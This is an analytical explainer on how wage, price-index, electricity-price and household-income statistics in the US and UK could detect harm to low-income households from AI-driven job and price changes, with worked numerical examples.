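A cashier who earns $16 an hour loses $160 a week if her manager cuts her weekly hours from 34 to 24, but her hourly wage stays the same. Average hourly earnings would rise slightly, because the average would include fewer low-paid hours. Average weekly earnings, which BLS calculates by dividing payroll by the number of jobs, would fall.

Average weekly earnings can also change because the mix of jobs changes. In the year to September 2026, real hourly earnings fell by 0.5%, but the average working week lengthened by 0.6% and real weekly earnings were unchanged. The week could have lengthened because people worked longer shifts or because part-time jobs disappeared. The payroll survey also counts jobs rather than people, so someone with two part-time jobs appears as two jobs with low weekly pay.

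The full-time percentiles can miss cuts in hours. A warehouse worker who goes from 38 hours a week to 30 no longer counts as full-time, which can raise the 10th percentile for the remaining workers. The survey's interviewers also ask about "usual" earnings, which they define, if asked, as what a person earns in more than half the weeks worked over the past four or five months. A new cut in hours could therefore take two or three months to count as usual.

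LISEP's weekly earnings measure includes part-time workers and unemployed people who are looking for work. In the third quarter of 2025, the measure was 0.1% lower than a year earlier after inflation, while the official median for full-time workers was 1.3% higher. LISEP attributed most of the gap to rising unemployment. At the 25th percentile, its measure fell 2.1%, to $617 a week. The measure captures job losses better than the official median does, but it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work and covers individual earnings rather than household income.

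### Are low earners gaining or losing ground?

Average pay lost ground to prices during 2026. According to BLS, real average hourly earnings were 1.2% higher than a year earlier in February, but 0.8% lower in May and 0.5% lower in September. September's is the latest annual figure because BLS did not collect prices in October 2025, so the November comparison sets pay growth of 3.0% against September's inflation rate of 3.7%. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, estimated that real private-sector wages fell 0.4% in the year to the second quarter, and partly blamed energy prices, driven up by the conflict in Iran. A price shock of that size would make an AI effect on pay hard to detect.

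Low unemployment did not prevent the fall. *The Chart that Explains Work in America* (Garcia and Glasner, 2026) found that almost all the broad wage growth of the past three decades came in periods when unemployment stayed at or below 5% for at least three years. It cites the past year as evidence that a tight labour market is not always enough to produce broad wage growth.

BLS's *Quartiles and selected deciles of usual weekly earnings* shows how earnings changed at different pay levels. The table compares its figures for full-time workers in the third quarter of 2026 with those for a year earlier, when prices were 3.5% lower on average.

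| Weekly pay, full-time workers | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change | After inflation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10th percentile | $616 | $634 | +2.9% | −0.6% |
| 25th percentile | $818 | $849 | +3.8% | +0.3% |
| Median | $1,214 | $1,232 | +1.5% | −2.0% |
| 75th percentile | $1,898 | $1,908 | +0.5% | −2.9% |
| 90th percentile | $2,903 | $2,919 | +0.6% | −2.8% |

Pay at the bottom roughly kept up with prices, but pay in the middle and at the top did not. Differences of about a percentage point could be noise. BLS notes that people tend to report round figures such as $500, which can make a percentile near such a figure move too slowly.

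Pay growth at the bottom looks stronger in bank data. *The Institute Employment Report* (Bank of America Institute, 2026) tracks pay arriving in customers' accounts and groups households into thirds by estimated income. In July 2026, after-tax pay was 5.2% higher than a year earlier for the lower third, compared with 4.3% for the middle third and 4.2% for the upper third. This was the first time since December 2024 that pay had grown faster for lower-income households than for higher-income ones. The number of customers receiving a paycheck also grew fastest in the lower third and fell slightly in the middle. In August, the Bank of America Institute reported that pay growth was still higher for the lower third, at 4.7%, than for the upper third, at 3.5%.

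Other evidence points to weak pay growth at the bottom. The Economic Policy Institute found that the real 10th-percentile wage fell by 0.3% in 2025, to $14.56 an hour, while the median grew by 0.8%. The 10th-percentile wage had grown by 2.4% a year from 2019 to 2024. Bank of America's data looked much worse a few months before July. In March 2026 pay had risen by 1% for lower-income households and 5.6% for higher-income ones, the widest gap since the series began in 2015, according to Bloomberg's *US Wage Gains Increasingly K-Shaped in Largest Divide Since 2015* (2026). In April the figures were 1.5% and 6.0%, according to Bank of America Institute.

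Much of this disagreement arises because the sources cover different periods. The Economic Policy Institute's figures cover 2025, and Poleg's 12-month averages to June 2026 include many months from before the reversal. The bank's July figure and the BLS table both cover the summer of 2026, and in both, low-paid workers did better than high-paid ones.

The bank measures take-home pay rather than hourly wages, and take-home pay can rise without a raise. If a worker earns $600 a week and her employer withholds $45 in tax instead of $60, her take-home pay rises by 2.8%. Bank of America Institute suggested that some lower-income households had reduced their withholding after the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 tax law, and that this could affect growth for a year. That might help explain how growth for the lower third went from 1% to 5.2% in four months, which would be very fast for wages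 alone. Household pay also rises when someone works longer hours or another family member finds a job, and hourly wage data don't capture either change.

The bank's second explanation is that more low-paid workers were changing jobs and getting bigger raises when they did. The typical raise for a job changer was 12.5% in July 2026, the highest in more than three years, and the rate of job changing had risen most among people paid weekly. Fortune (2025) reported a typical raise of 7% for July 2025. If job changers account for most of the improvement, workers who stayed in their jobs may have gained much less.

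The bank's lower third is broader than the bottom fifth of households and excludes households without a bank account. Some of its customers also seem to be under financial pressure despite the pay growth. The share with income from gig work was 0.4 percentage points higher in June than a year earlier, and nearly half of gig workers had done gig work in only one of the past 12 months. The bank interprets this as people topping up their regular pay when money is tight. The bank's estimates can also change, as when it revised July job growth from 2.0% to 1.8% a month later.

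Most likely, low-paid workers were doing better than high-paid ones by summer 2026, but the lowest-paid were at best keeping up with prices. The effect of tax withholding is the easiest part of this to check. If lower withholding caused most of the reversal in the bank's data, growth for the lower third should drop back by mid-2027, when both years being compared will include it.

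## Consumer prices and the cost of living for poorer households

Whether pay has kept up with prices depends on which price index is used. The usual US choice is the consumer price index (CPI), published about ten days after the month ends. BLS's monthly release, *Consumer Price Index* (2026), describes a survey of prices at about 22,000 shops and service providers and 6,000 housing units. BLS weights each item by its share of all spending by urban households, so a household that spends $80,000 a year counts four times as much as one that spends $20,000.

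Suppose the price of essentials such as food, rent and power rises by 6%, and the price of everything else rises by 1%.

| | Poorer household | Richer household | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total spending | $20,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| Spending on essentials | $15,000 (75%) | $40,000 (50%) | $55,000 (55%) |
| Inflation | 4.75% | 3.5% | 3.75% |

Suppose the price of essentials rises by 6% and other prices rise by 1%. A consumer price index that gives essentials a weight of 55% rises by 0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 1 = 3.75%. For a poorer household that spends 75% of its budget on essentials, prices rise by 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.75%. If the household's income rises by 3.75%, in line with the index, official statistics would show no change in its real income. But if it earns and spends $20,000, its costs rise by $950 and its income by only $750.

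In 2021 the bottom fifth of US urban households accounted for 11.4% of spending and the top fifth for 33.2%, so official inflation has been closest to the inflation rate of the second-highest fifth. The bottom fifth spent 14.8% of its budget on rent, compared with 3.8% for the top fifth. It also spent larger shares on groceries and utilities.

### Inflation by income group

BLS recalculates the CPI with separate weights for each fifth of households, ranked by income adjusted for household size. From 2006 to 2023, prices rose by 2.66% a year for the bottom fifth, 2.38% for the top fifth and 2.48% in the official index. The gap between bottom and top added up to 7.7 percentage points over the period. A version that accounts for people switching away from items that become more expensive gives a wider gap, about 0.4 percentage points a year.

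The gap reached 1.38 points in August 2008, almost vanished by September 2009 and was slightly negative throughout 2015 and 2016. It widened again when inflation surged, to 0.82 points in July 2022, and was 0.48 points at the end of 2023. Most of these swings came before AI could plausibly have affected prices, so a gap of half a point would not be evidence of an AI effect.

These indexes are published too late to give an early warning. BLS plans one release each March covering the previous year, so the January figure would be more than a year old when published (*R-CPI-I and R-C-CPI-I Homepage*). The published data end in December 2024, as does a Cleveland Fed study comparing price and wage growth across income groups (Luduvice, Truss-Williams and Walker, 2025).

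The delay is avoidable because the calculation needs no new price data. In *Distributional Consumer Price Indices*, Jaravel built a public database that applies each group's spending weights to the official prices. It covers 2002 onwards and can be updated within hours of each monthly release. Real inequality between income fifths grew about 45% faster when measured with separate price indexes than with a single index. In *Inflation inequality meets wage compression*, Dube used the same database to adjust wages in each tenth of the wage distribution for that group's own inflation rate, since a single national index may overstate real wage gains at the bottom.

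Gindelsky and Martin (2026), in *Rethinking inflation inequality*, dispute that poor households consistently face higher inflation. They used the price data behind the national accounts and found much smaller gaps, mainly because financial services, which richer households buy more of, had become more expensive. The result depends partly on how one values banking services that customers pay for indirectly, for example by accepting low interest on deposits. An earlier version, *Rethinking inflation heterogeneity* (2025), notes that Carloni treated these services differently and found persistently higher inflation for low-income groups. This dispute matters less for detecting harm, because the inflation rate of poor households is a better signal than the gap between their inflation and that of richer households. The gap would narrow if financial services for the rich became more expensive,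 even if poor households' rent did not fall.

### The UK's Household Costs Indices

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes Household Costs Indices every quarter. They weight all households equally rather than by spending, and include mortgage interest and council tax, which the CPI leaves out. ONS represents low-income households by the second-lowest tenth by income, because the lowest tenth is an unusual mix of households. This makes the series steadier but leaves the poorest households out of the comparison.

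In the year to September 2026, costs rose by 4.1% for low-income households and 3.7% for high-income households (the second-highest tenth), while the CPI rose by 3.5%. Three months earlier, the low-income rate was 2.7%, slightly below the high-income rate of 2.8%. The main cause of the reversal was the regulator's July increase in its energy price cap, which raised a typical bill by about 13%. Gas went up by around 24% and electricity by 5%, largely because of wholesale gas prices, so the rise does not indicate data-centre demand.

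The gap had also opened and closed before. The Royal Statistical Society's *Renters and low-income households suffer most from inflation* (2025) describes a wide gap during the cost-of-living crisis, after which low-income inflation stayed close to the CPI from March 2024 to April 2025. By June 2025 it was higher again, at 4.1% compared with 3.6%. These episodes nearly cancelled out over the longer term. Coles's *Homeowners with mortgages hit hardest by inflation over five years* (2026) reports ONS figures showing that costs rose by 33.9% for low earners and 33.6% for high earners in the five years to March 2026. Households with mortgages had the largest increase, at 37.6%. A five-year total does not show the months when the gap is wide, which a family without savings still has to get through.

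ONS published the July to September figures on 27 November, so September's figure was eight weeks old and July's was seventeen. Publishing this quickly makes the figures less accurate. ONS had to use 2025 weights for 2026 because of delays in processing the spending survey, and it expects to revise the figures.

### What the group indexes miss

The US research indexes use the same prices for rich and poor households and adjust only for how each group divides its budget. Suppose a store-brand pasta rises from $1.00 to $1.20 and a premium brand from $2.00 to $2.10. If households overall spend the same amount on each, the average increase is 12.5%. Every income group's index would use that figure, even though a family that buys only the store brand pays 20% more.

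Studies using barcode records can capture these differences. *Measuring cost of living inequality during an inflation surge* (2025), from the Institute for Fiscal Studies in London, calculates inflation for each household. It covers fast-moving goods such as food and drink, as its 2026 version specifies. Over nine quarters from mid-2021, prices rose by 26.2% on average, but by 7.4 percentage points less for the top tenth of households by spending than for the bottom tenth. If these goods made up 15% of a poor household's budget, a 7.4-point gap would add about 1.1 points to the rise in its overall costs. That effect is large, but the study appeared well over a year after the period it describes.

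Poor households also lose when cheap products disappear. If a shop stops selling a $1.00 bag of rice and the cheapest one left costs $1.60, a family that relied on it pays 60% more for rice. The consumer price index may show little of this increase if statisticians treat the more expensive rice as a better product.

The US CPI also leaves out interest on credit cards and other consumer loans. A household with a $3,000 card balance pays an extra $150 a year if the interest rate rises from 25% to 30%, which is 0.75% of a $20,000 budget. UK figures include mortgage interest, but this mostly affects better-off households. In September 2026, it added 0.22 percentage points to inflation for high-income households and 0.06 points for low-income households.

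Some households cannot get the prices recorded in the consumer price index. If the nearest supermarket closes and a family without a car has to use a corner shop, its weekly grocery bill might rise from $80 to $95, even though neither shop has changed a price. Someone who cannot get credit may have to pay for insurance in monthly instalments that cost more than the annual price. The US index also excludes the spending patterns of rural households outside metropolitan areas.

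### How AI could change relative prices

AI could raise some prices and lower others, and the changes could cancel out in the index. Suppose the poorer household in the earlier example spends 5% of its budget on electricity and 2% on services that AI might make cheaper, such as tutoring and tax advice. The richer household spends 2% on electricity and 4% on those services. If electricity prices rise by 18% and prices for the services fall by 13%, the index does not change, but the poorer household pays $128 more a year and the richer one pays $128 less.

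US technology prices have recently moved in different directions. EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026) calculated that rate from the three months to October. Over the same months, BLS data show that prices for internet services fell about 2.5%. The two changes nearly cancel out in the headline index because internet services have almost three times the weight of computers. Fees for tax preparation and accounting fell by almost 3%, but BLS bases that series on an unusually small sample, and the figures do not show whether AI contributed to the drop.

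Cheaper phone and internet services would help poor households more than rich ones, relative to their budgets. In 2021 the poorest fifth of households spent 4.5% of their budgets on communication, and the richest fifth spent 3.3%. So the effect of AI on living costs depends heavily on which digital services become cheaper.

### Data centres and electricity bills

US electricity prices rose by 5.1% in the year to September 2025, while prices overall rose by about 3% (Washington Examiner, *Energy costs and electricity prices continue to soar*, 2025). Storrow (2026), in *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*, cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that retail electricity prices rose by 2.5% after inflation in 2025, and suggests that data-centre construction may have begun to outpace some regional grids. The gap was smaller in 2026, when BLS's monthly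 changes from March to October added up to about 2.7% for electricity and 2.2% for all items.

Higher electricity bills alone do not show that data centres are responsible. Rhodium Group, a research firm, found that residential electricity prices had risen by 33% since 2019. Data-centre demand put upward pressure on prices, but so did gas exports, armed conflicts and rising costs for wind and solar power.

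The best attempt to isolate the effect of data centres on electricity prices, *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), found that data centres lowered prices in US states from 2015 to 2024. A simple comparison of states could mislead, because developers may choose states where they expect cheap power. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947 to predict where data centres would go. They argue that, after allowing for population and economic output, the plan should affect electricity prices only through data centres. They estimate that each 10% increase in data-centre capacity lowered household prices by about 0.4%. The average customer lived in a state where capacity grew by 160% from 2019 to 2024, which implies a reduction of about 6%.

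They reason that grids have large fixed costs, which are spread over more units of electricity when there are more customers. This works only while the grid can add capacity cheaply, and they warn that future supply limits could reverse the effect. The highway plan is a fairly weak predictor of data-centre locations, which makes the size of the estimate uncertain, although a test designed for weak predictors ruled out a price increase. The lead researcher works at EPRI, a research institute that the power industry helps fund.

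Supply limits were already visible in PJM, the grid that stretches from New Jersey to Chicago. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available, at prices set by auction. The grid's independent market monitor found that forecast data-centre demand added $7.3 billion to the cost of one auction, according to Straight Arrow News' *Surging energy prices drive inflation to 3%*. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the energy consultancy E3, notes that few quantitative studies cover data centres and household rates, and that most use historical data. E3's own analysis attributed about half of the price jump between two PJM auctions to growing demand and the rest to other causes, including plant closures and rule changes.

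Those auction costs reach households slowly. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) found only weak, mixed and small evidence that data centres had raised bills in their own areas. It explained that this is unsurprising because utilities usually need a regulator's permission to recover new costs, and they spread them across their whole territory. A comparison of neighbourhoods could therefore show no increase even if everyone's bill had gone up. The auctions give an earlier warning than bills, but how much households eventually pay depends on regulators.

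*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 announced data-centre projects in Texas, with a combined demand of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In a representative case, serving them would raise household electricity costs by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, with 68% of the increase coming from higher wholesale prices. Allowing new gas plants near the data centres would cut the increase to 0.92 cents. These results assume that the announced projects go ahead, and many may not.

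An increase of 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $197 a year to the bill of a household that uses 12,000 kilowatt-hours. That is about 1% of a $20,000 budget but only 0.25% of an $80,000 one. If both households in the earlier example used that much, the index would rise by 0.4%. Spread over the four years to 2030, that is about 0.1 points a year, too little to notice among ordinary changes in fuel prices. To detect it, analysts would need to track electricity prices separately and weight them by what poor households spend. Even then, a price index would not show which families had missed a payment or turned off the heating.

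### The quality of the price data

The US Consumer Price Index has become less reliable since 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index*, it draws on roughly 100,000 prices for goods and services a month and 8,000 rents. In 2025 BLS stopped collecting prices in some cities and, according to Talking Points Memo, cut collection by about 15% in the others. Heckman (2026) reported in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* that BLS and the Census Bureau had both lost many staff, and that experts expected the lost expertise to take time to replace.

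When a price is missing, BLS estimates it. One fallback uses less closely matched data, either prices for the same item in another area or prices for related items in the same area, according to Apollo's *Significant increase in the share of alternate estimation in the CPI* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025) reports that this method's share of estimated prices rose from 9% in February 2025 to 36% in August. These are shares of estimated prices, not of all prices, so the national index may have changed little. But if discount shops in one city raise their prices and BLS estimates the missing ones from prices elsewhere, the index will miss the increase.

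The October 2025 shutdown stopped price collection and left the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) with no new rents to use. BLS carried the earlier rents forward, in effect assuming no change, and expected the distortion to last until April 2026. Because the poorest fifth of households spends about twice as large a share of its budget on rent as urban households overall, the error would have affected its measured inflation most.

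The shutdown also stopped the survey that supplies the index's spending weights, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collected no spending data for October or November 2025. BLS based the 2026 weights on 2024 spending. If it keeps to that schedule, it will base the 2027 weights on the incomplete 2025 data. The loss matters more for low-income households because their data were already sparse. In 2021, a year with no such gap, the bottom fifth had no recorded spending in 14% of the item-area combinations that BLS samples, compared with 1% for all urban households. BLS fills these blanks with data from broader areas, which makes the index for poor households more complete but less specific to them.

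## Real household income by percentile

Household income statistics include people without jobs, whom wage figures leave out. Statisticians add up everything the members of a household receive, including wages, self-employment earnings, pensions, benefits and interest, then rank households by the total. If a clerk loses her job, her household stays in the ranking, usually in a lower place. If enough households near the bottom lose pay, hours or jobs, the 10th percentile of household income falls.

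News reports usually lead with the median, the income of the household in the middle. The Minneapolis Fed's *What's in a median* points out that the median reflects most households' experience only when all the percentiles move together. They did not in 2025. Real median household income rose 2.6% to $87,460, the highest since records began in 1967, and income at the 90th percentile rose 1.7% to about $261,300, but income at the 10th percentile, about $20,010, did not change significantly (Contreras, 2026, *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground*).

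### Before and after benefits

Market income is what a household gets from work and property before taxes and benefits. Disposable income is market income minus taxes plus cash or near-cash benefits such as food aid. Suppose a clerk earns $30,000, her husband earns $24,000 in a shop, and AI eliminates her job. The table gives illustrative incomes at annual rates.

| | Both working | Clerk on unemployment benefits | After those benefits end |
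| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market income | $54,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Unemployment benefits | $0 | $15,000 | $0 |
| Food aid and tax credits | $0 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Taxes | −$4,000 | −$1,000 | $0 |
| Disposable income | $50,000 | $40,000 | $29,000 |

Market income falls by 56% at once. Disposable income falls by 20% at first and by 42% once the unemployment benefits run out, which in most states is about six months later. Market income therefore gives the earlier warning, but disposable income better reflects how the family is living. Market income also falls when people retire or go back to college, so it works best as a signal for working-age people.

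In the pandemic, an extreme case, disposable income alone would have shown the poorer half getting richer while jobs collapsed. *Real-Time Inequality* (Blanchet, Saez and Zucman, 2023) estimates that average market income for the bottom half of working-age adults fell from about $2,000 a month in February 2020 to about $1,500 in April and May. Expanded unemployment insurance added about $800 a month from May to July, and relief payments lifted disposable income to a peak of $4,000 in March 2021.

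Disposable income can also fall for reasons unrelated to work. Robert Greenstein of the Brookings Institution told Contreras that the 2025 figures may be the last before major federal cuts to the safety net appear in the data. If disposable income at the bottom of the distribution drops in 2026 or 2027 while market income holds steady, benefit cuts will be a more likely cause than AI.

### The annual US statistics

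The Census Bureau asks a sample of households each spring about their income in the previous calendar year. The main estimates in its *Income in the United States* report use "money income", which is income before tax, excluding non-cash benefits. Money income includes cash benefits such as Social Security and unemployment insurance, so it is neither market nor disposable income. In the example above, money income would fall from $54,000 to $39,000, and then to $24,000. The main percentiles are not adjusted for household size.

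The official poverty rate also uses money income, comparing each family's income with a threshold that depends on who is in the family (Bijou and Shrider, 2026, *Poverty in the United States*). In 2025 the rate was 10.2%, or about 34.5 million people, and it had fallen for three years in a row. The rate under the Supplemental Poverty Measure, which accounts for taxes, non-cash benefits, and housing, work and medical costs, was 13.1% and had not changed significantly.

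Trends in household income can differ before and after tax. Child poverty reached a record low in 2025 on the official measure, but the record low on the supplemental measure was in 2021, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Supplemental Poverty Measure Reveals That Child Poverty Hit Record Low in 2021*. Congress had expanded the child tax credit that year, and the official measure does not count tax credits. Between 2019 and 2020, the ratio of income at the 90th percentile to income at the 10th rose slightly before tax but fell after tax, according to the Census Bureau's *Post-tax Income Inequality Rose From 2009 to 2024* (2025).

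The annual figures arrive too late for an early warning. The Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026) appeared on 15 September 2026, eight and a half months after the end of the year it covers. A loss of income that began in January 2026 would not show in these figures until September 2027, and even then a loss of 1% a year at the 10th percentile could be too small to be statistically significant.

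The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, starts with total personal income for the whole country and divides it among households using surveys, tax records and administrative data, adjusting for household size. In June, BEA (2026) released full figures up to 2023, provisional figures for 2024, and an experimental nowcast (an estimate made before the full data exist) for 2025.

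The nowcast in BEA's *Distribution of Personal Income* shows income before inflation growing slowest for the bottom fifth, at 4.1%, and fastest for the second-lowest fifth, at 5.8%. Equitable Growth (2026) put real growth at 1.5% for the bottom fifth and 2.1% overall. These figures imply the same inflation rate, about 2.6%, for the bottom and top fifths. If prices had risen half a percentage point faster for the bottom fifth, its real growth would have been about 1%.

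BEA's 1.5% and the Census Bureau's flat 10th percentile can both be right, because BEA's figure is an average for a fifth of households and the 10th percentile is the income at a single point within that fifth. BEA's measure of personal income also includes what Medicaid and Medicare pay for people's care. If Medicaid pays a hospital more for the same operation, the patient's personal income rises even though she has no more money for rent.

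The nowcast could also miss harm from AI because it relies on past patterns. BEA uses machine learning to find how the distribution of income has moved with national totals, then applies those patterns to the latest totals. If AI raised total wages while cutting clerical pay, the model would have few past examples of that combination and might wrongly estimate that incomes rose for every group.

### Britain's household income figures

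The UK's main source is *Households Below Average Income*, which the Department for Work and Pensions usually publishes each March for the financial year that ended the previous March. It covers disposable income, adjusted for household size, before and after housing costs. The after-housing-costs measure is useful for tracking poor renters, since a rent increase lowers it even if their pay and benefits stay the same. The figures come out more slowly than in the US. A fall in income that began in April 2026 would first appear in the figures for 2026–27, due in March 2028.

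The best-known British poverty measure can also fall when poor households lose income. It counts a household as having a relatively low income if it receives less than 60% of the median. Suppose the median is £600 a week, so the line is £360, and a family gets £355. If AI cuts office pay and the median drops 3% to £582, the line drops to about £349. The family would then no longer count as poor, even if its income fell to £352. The Department for Work and Pensions also publishes a measure whose line rises only with prices, and that is the better one for detecting harm from AI.

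### Benefits that surveys miss

All these surveys depend on people reporting their income correctly, and many people don't. *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error* (Meyer, Mittag and colleagues, 2026) linked the Census Bureau's income survey to administrative records covering more than two decades. For nearly half of the eighteen kinds of income and benefit receipt it checked, the survey's total was off by more than 40%.

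Most of the bias came from people who received a payment and did not report it. This underreporting also affects the data for households that did not answer, because the Census Bureau fills in their missing answers using those of households that did. Meyer and colleagues conclude that more accurate reporting would improve the data more than higher response rates would.

Underreporting of benefits could exaggerate the income loss from an AI shock. In the clerk example, the family receives $17,000 in benefits while she draws unemployment insurance. If families like hers report only 60% of their benefits on average, the survey would record disposable income of $33,200 instead of $40,000, and a 20% drop would look like 34%. Measured poverty would be too high, and so would its increase, because the family had no benefits to underreport before the job loss. A rise in underreporting could even make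 income appear to fall when it had not.

Non-response is a smaller problem by this measure, but Census Bureau researchers reported in September 2026 that it was still biasing the income and poverty estimates, as it had for six years. Better-off households have been more likely to answer since the pandemic, which makes incomes look higher than they are.

### Realtime Inequality

Blanchet and colleagues built their monthly estimates to shorten the wait for data. They combine public sources in several steps and publish the estimates on a website called Realtime Inequality.

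"Real-Time Inequality" (Blanchet, Saez and Zucman) starts with annual files that divide all US national income among adults, mainly using tax records. Tax data take up to two years to arrive, so the latest file is always out of date. Tax records also lack education and race, so the paper fills these in for each record from a similar person in household surveys.

Next they rescale the old file to match current national totals. If wages in the file add up to $10 trillion and BEA's latest monthly figure is $10.5 trillion at an annual rate, they raise every wage in the file by 5%. They do the same separately for profits, rents, interest, Social Security and other types of income. Matching benefits to the national totals avoids much of the underreporting in surveys, but they still have to guess who receives the money.

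Rescaling alone assumes that everyone's wages move together, which fails badly in recessions. In the third step, the researchers therefore add or remove jobs in the file until employment rates for groups defined by race, education, gender, age and marital status follow those in the monthly jobs survey. They use weekly benefit claims to determine how many people should be receiving unemployment insurance.

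The fourth step updates the spread of wages. The Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which BLS compiles from employers' unemployment insurance records, covers about 95% of employees. It gives the number of jobs and the average pay for each industry in each county. The researchers treat the workers in each of these roughly one million cells as identical, then correct for differences in pay within each cell. For the bottom 80% of wages, they average the result with wages from the jobs survey. Finally, when Congress creates a new benefit, they use the programme's rules to work out who gets it.

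BEA publishes most monthly income totals about four weeks after the month ends, so an estimate for the bottom half can appear within about a month. Full quarterly estimates for all groups take a month longer than the first GDP figure because they depend on data on corporate profits.

The estimates describe what annual income would be if the current month's conditions lasted a year. This keeps ordinary month-to-month swings from being counted as inequality, but it also hides them. A waiter who earns $3,500 in June and $1,200 in July may miss July's rent, and the annualised estimate would not show it.

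### How accurate the monthly estimates are

Blanchet and colleagues tested the method on each year from 1976 to 2019. They updated the previous year's file and compared the result with the file they later built from that year's tax data. They report getting the direction of growth right about 80% to 90% of the time across income groups. The results for the bottom half are more mixed.

| Bottom half, growth over one year | Direction correct | Typical error (points) | Average bias (points) |
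| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market income, all 44 years | 82% | 2.1 | −0.8 |
| Market income, 12 recession and recovery years | 92% | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| Disposable income, all 44 years | 70% | 2.5 | −1.6 |
| Disposable income, 12 recession and recovery years | 75% | 3.3 | −2.8 |

The typical error here is the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. A negative bias means the method predicted too little growth.

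The method works well for market income, especially in recessions, when it got the direction of change right in 11 of 12 years. Over two-year periods, it was right 91% of the time. Actual growth in the bottom half's market income varied from year to year by about 4 percentage points, roughly twice the typical error, so the estimates are informative.

The site's estimates of disposable income growth were about as accurate as guessing the average growth rate every year, because actual growth varied by 2.4 points a year and the typical error was 2.5. The estimates were too low partly because the back-test left out new benefits that Congress created in past recessions, such as the 2008 tax credits, which the researchers would now include. These errors are still a reason to use the site's market income figures for early warning and to treat its disposable income figures with caution.

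The method is most successful at showing that the poorer half's income recovers more slowly than national income. Between February and April 2020, real national income per adult fell 15%, while the bottom half's market income fell 33%. After the 2008 recession, the bottom half of working-age adults took eight years and one month to regain their earlier market income. When average income had recovered, theirs was still 10% below its earlier level.

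### Would the method catch an AI shock?

A recession tends to hit whole industries, such as construction or restaurants. AI may instead remove one occupation from many industries at once, and the method is weakest in that case.

For example, a hospital system that makes up one cell in the employer data might employ 20 clerks at $40,000 and 80 other staff at $70,000, for an average of $64,000. If AI replaced all the clerks, the data would show the job losses, but the rise in average pay to $70,000 would look like a 9% raise for everyone. The jobs survey, which supplies the other half of the wage estimate, would offset some of this error.

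In the back-test, the method's largest errors were for the top 1% in 1987 and 1988, when it predicted much less growth than there was. Blanchet and colleagues suggest that executives' pay may have jumped within most industries and counties after a cut in top tax rates, and that averages by industry and county missed much of the rise. The method could similarly miss a fall in clerical pay within every industry.

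The third step has a related problem. When a group's employment rate falls, the method removes jobs at random from people in that group, without regard to occupation. If the workers losing jobs are receptionists with low-paid husbands, the method may instead remove jobs from women of the same age, race and education whose husbands earn far more. Total employment would be right, but the job losses would be assigned to the wrong households.

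The method also assumes that the distribution of business and capital income stays fixed in the short run. If AI moves income from wages to profits, the rescaling will capture the shift and assign most of the gain to the top. But if freelance illustrators and translators lost $5 billion of work while self-employed consultants gained $5 billion, total self-employment income would be unchanged, and the estimates would not show the losses until the tax data came in.

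The most serious limit for poor households is that the lowest group, the bottom half of adults, is large enough to hide losses among the poorest. Suppose average incomes in the five lowest tenths of adults are $4,000, $12,000, $20,000, $28,000 and $36,000. If the bottom tenth loses 20% and the other four gain 1%, the bottom half's average income still rises by about 0.2%. The researchers avoid finer groups partly because most of the bottom quarter of working-age adults have no job, so their market income is close to zero. Disposable income matters most for these people, but that series has the weaker record.

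A large loss of clerical jobs might also fall within the margin of error. The typical error is about 2 points, so a change in the bottom half's market income has to be about 4 points out of the ordinary to stand out. The roughly 3 million lower-income office and administrative workers in highly exposed jobs earn about $28,000 a year each, or $85 billion in total. Before the pandemic, the bottom half of working-age adults, roughly 100 million people, had market income of about $2,000 a month each, or $2.4 trillion a year in total. Losing all 3 million jobs would therefore lower the bottom half's market income by about 3.5%. This rough figure suggests that the monthly estimates would show a collapse in clerical work only if it happened quickly or spread to other jobs.

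Timely estimates are still useful because they can give early signals that an annual survey cannot. For example, Equitable Growth's *Personal Income in the United States nudges up in May* reported that personal income had fallen 0.76% in six months, and that lower-income households had lost the most over the latest three months. Rising energy prices make this fall weak evidence about AI.

### Monthly poverty rates

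Poverty rates directly measure the bottom of the income distribution. Two groups of researchers have developed ways to estimate them every month from the monthly jobs survey, which collects detailed data on work but very little on income.

Zachary Parolin and colleagues at Columbia University estimate family income each month. They use the annual income survey to learn how a family's income depends on its members' characteristics and work, then apply that relationship to families in the monthly survey and add the benefits they would receive under current rules. The estimate is ready about two weeks after the monthly data. They checked it against the Survey of Income and Program Participation, which records income month by month, and the trends from 2004 to 2016 matched closely.

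Jeehoon Han, Bruce Meyer and James Sullivan use a single question already in the jobs survey, on the family's total income over the past 12 months. The answers are crude because respondents choose from a list of income bands. The researchers compared the results with fuller income and spending data for earlier years and found that the trends agreed well enough to be useful.

The two methods gave different results for 2020. Han, Meyer and Sullivan found that poverty fell from 10.9% in January and February to 9.4% in April to June, as government aid arrived. Parolin and colleagues found that the monthly rate rose from 15% in February to 16.7% in September, when most of that aid had ended. Besides covering different months, the first study measures income over the past 12 months and the second over a single month. Someone who lost a $2,500-a-month job three months ago has no pay this month but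 has earned $22,500 over the past 12 months. The monthly measure therefore reacts sooner, but it also fluctuates more, since many families with children receive much of their year's benefits in a single tax refund.

Both measures are slow to show some income losses from AI. If a clerk keeps her job but takes a pay cut, the Columbia estimate won't reflect the cut until the next annual survey updates the link between work and income. Han, Meyer and Sullivan's measure would include the cut, but only a twelfth of it after the first month and half after six. Both are also affected by the jobs survey's problems, including the missing month of October 2025 and the falling response rate, and neither is an official statistic that an agency has to keep publishing.

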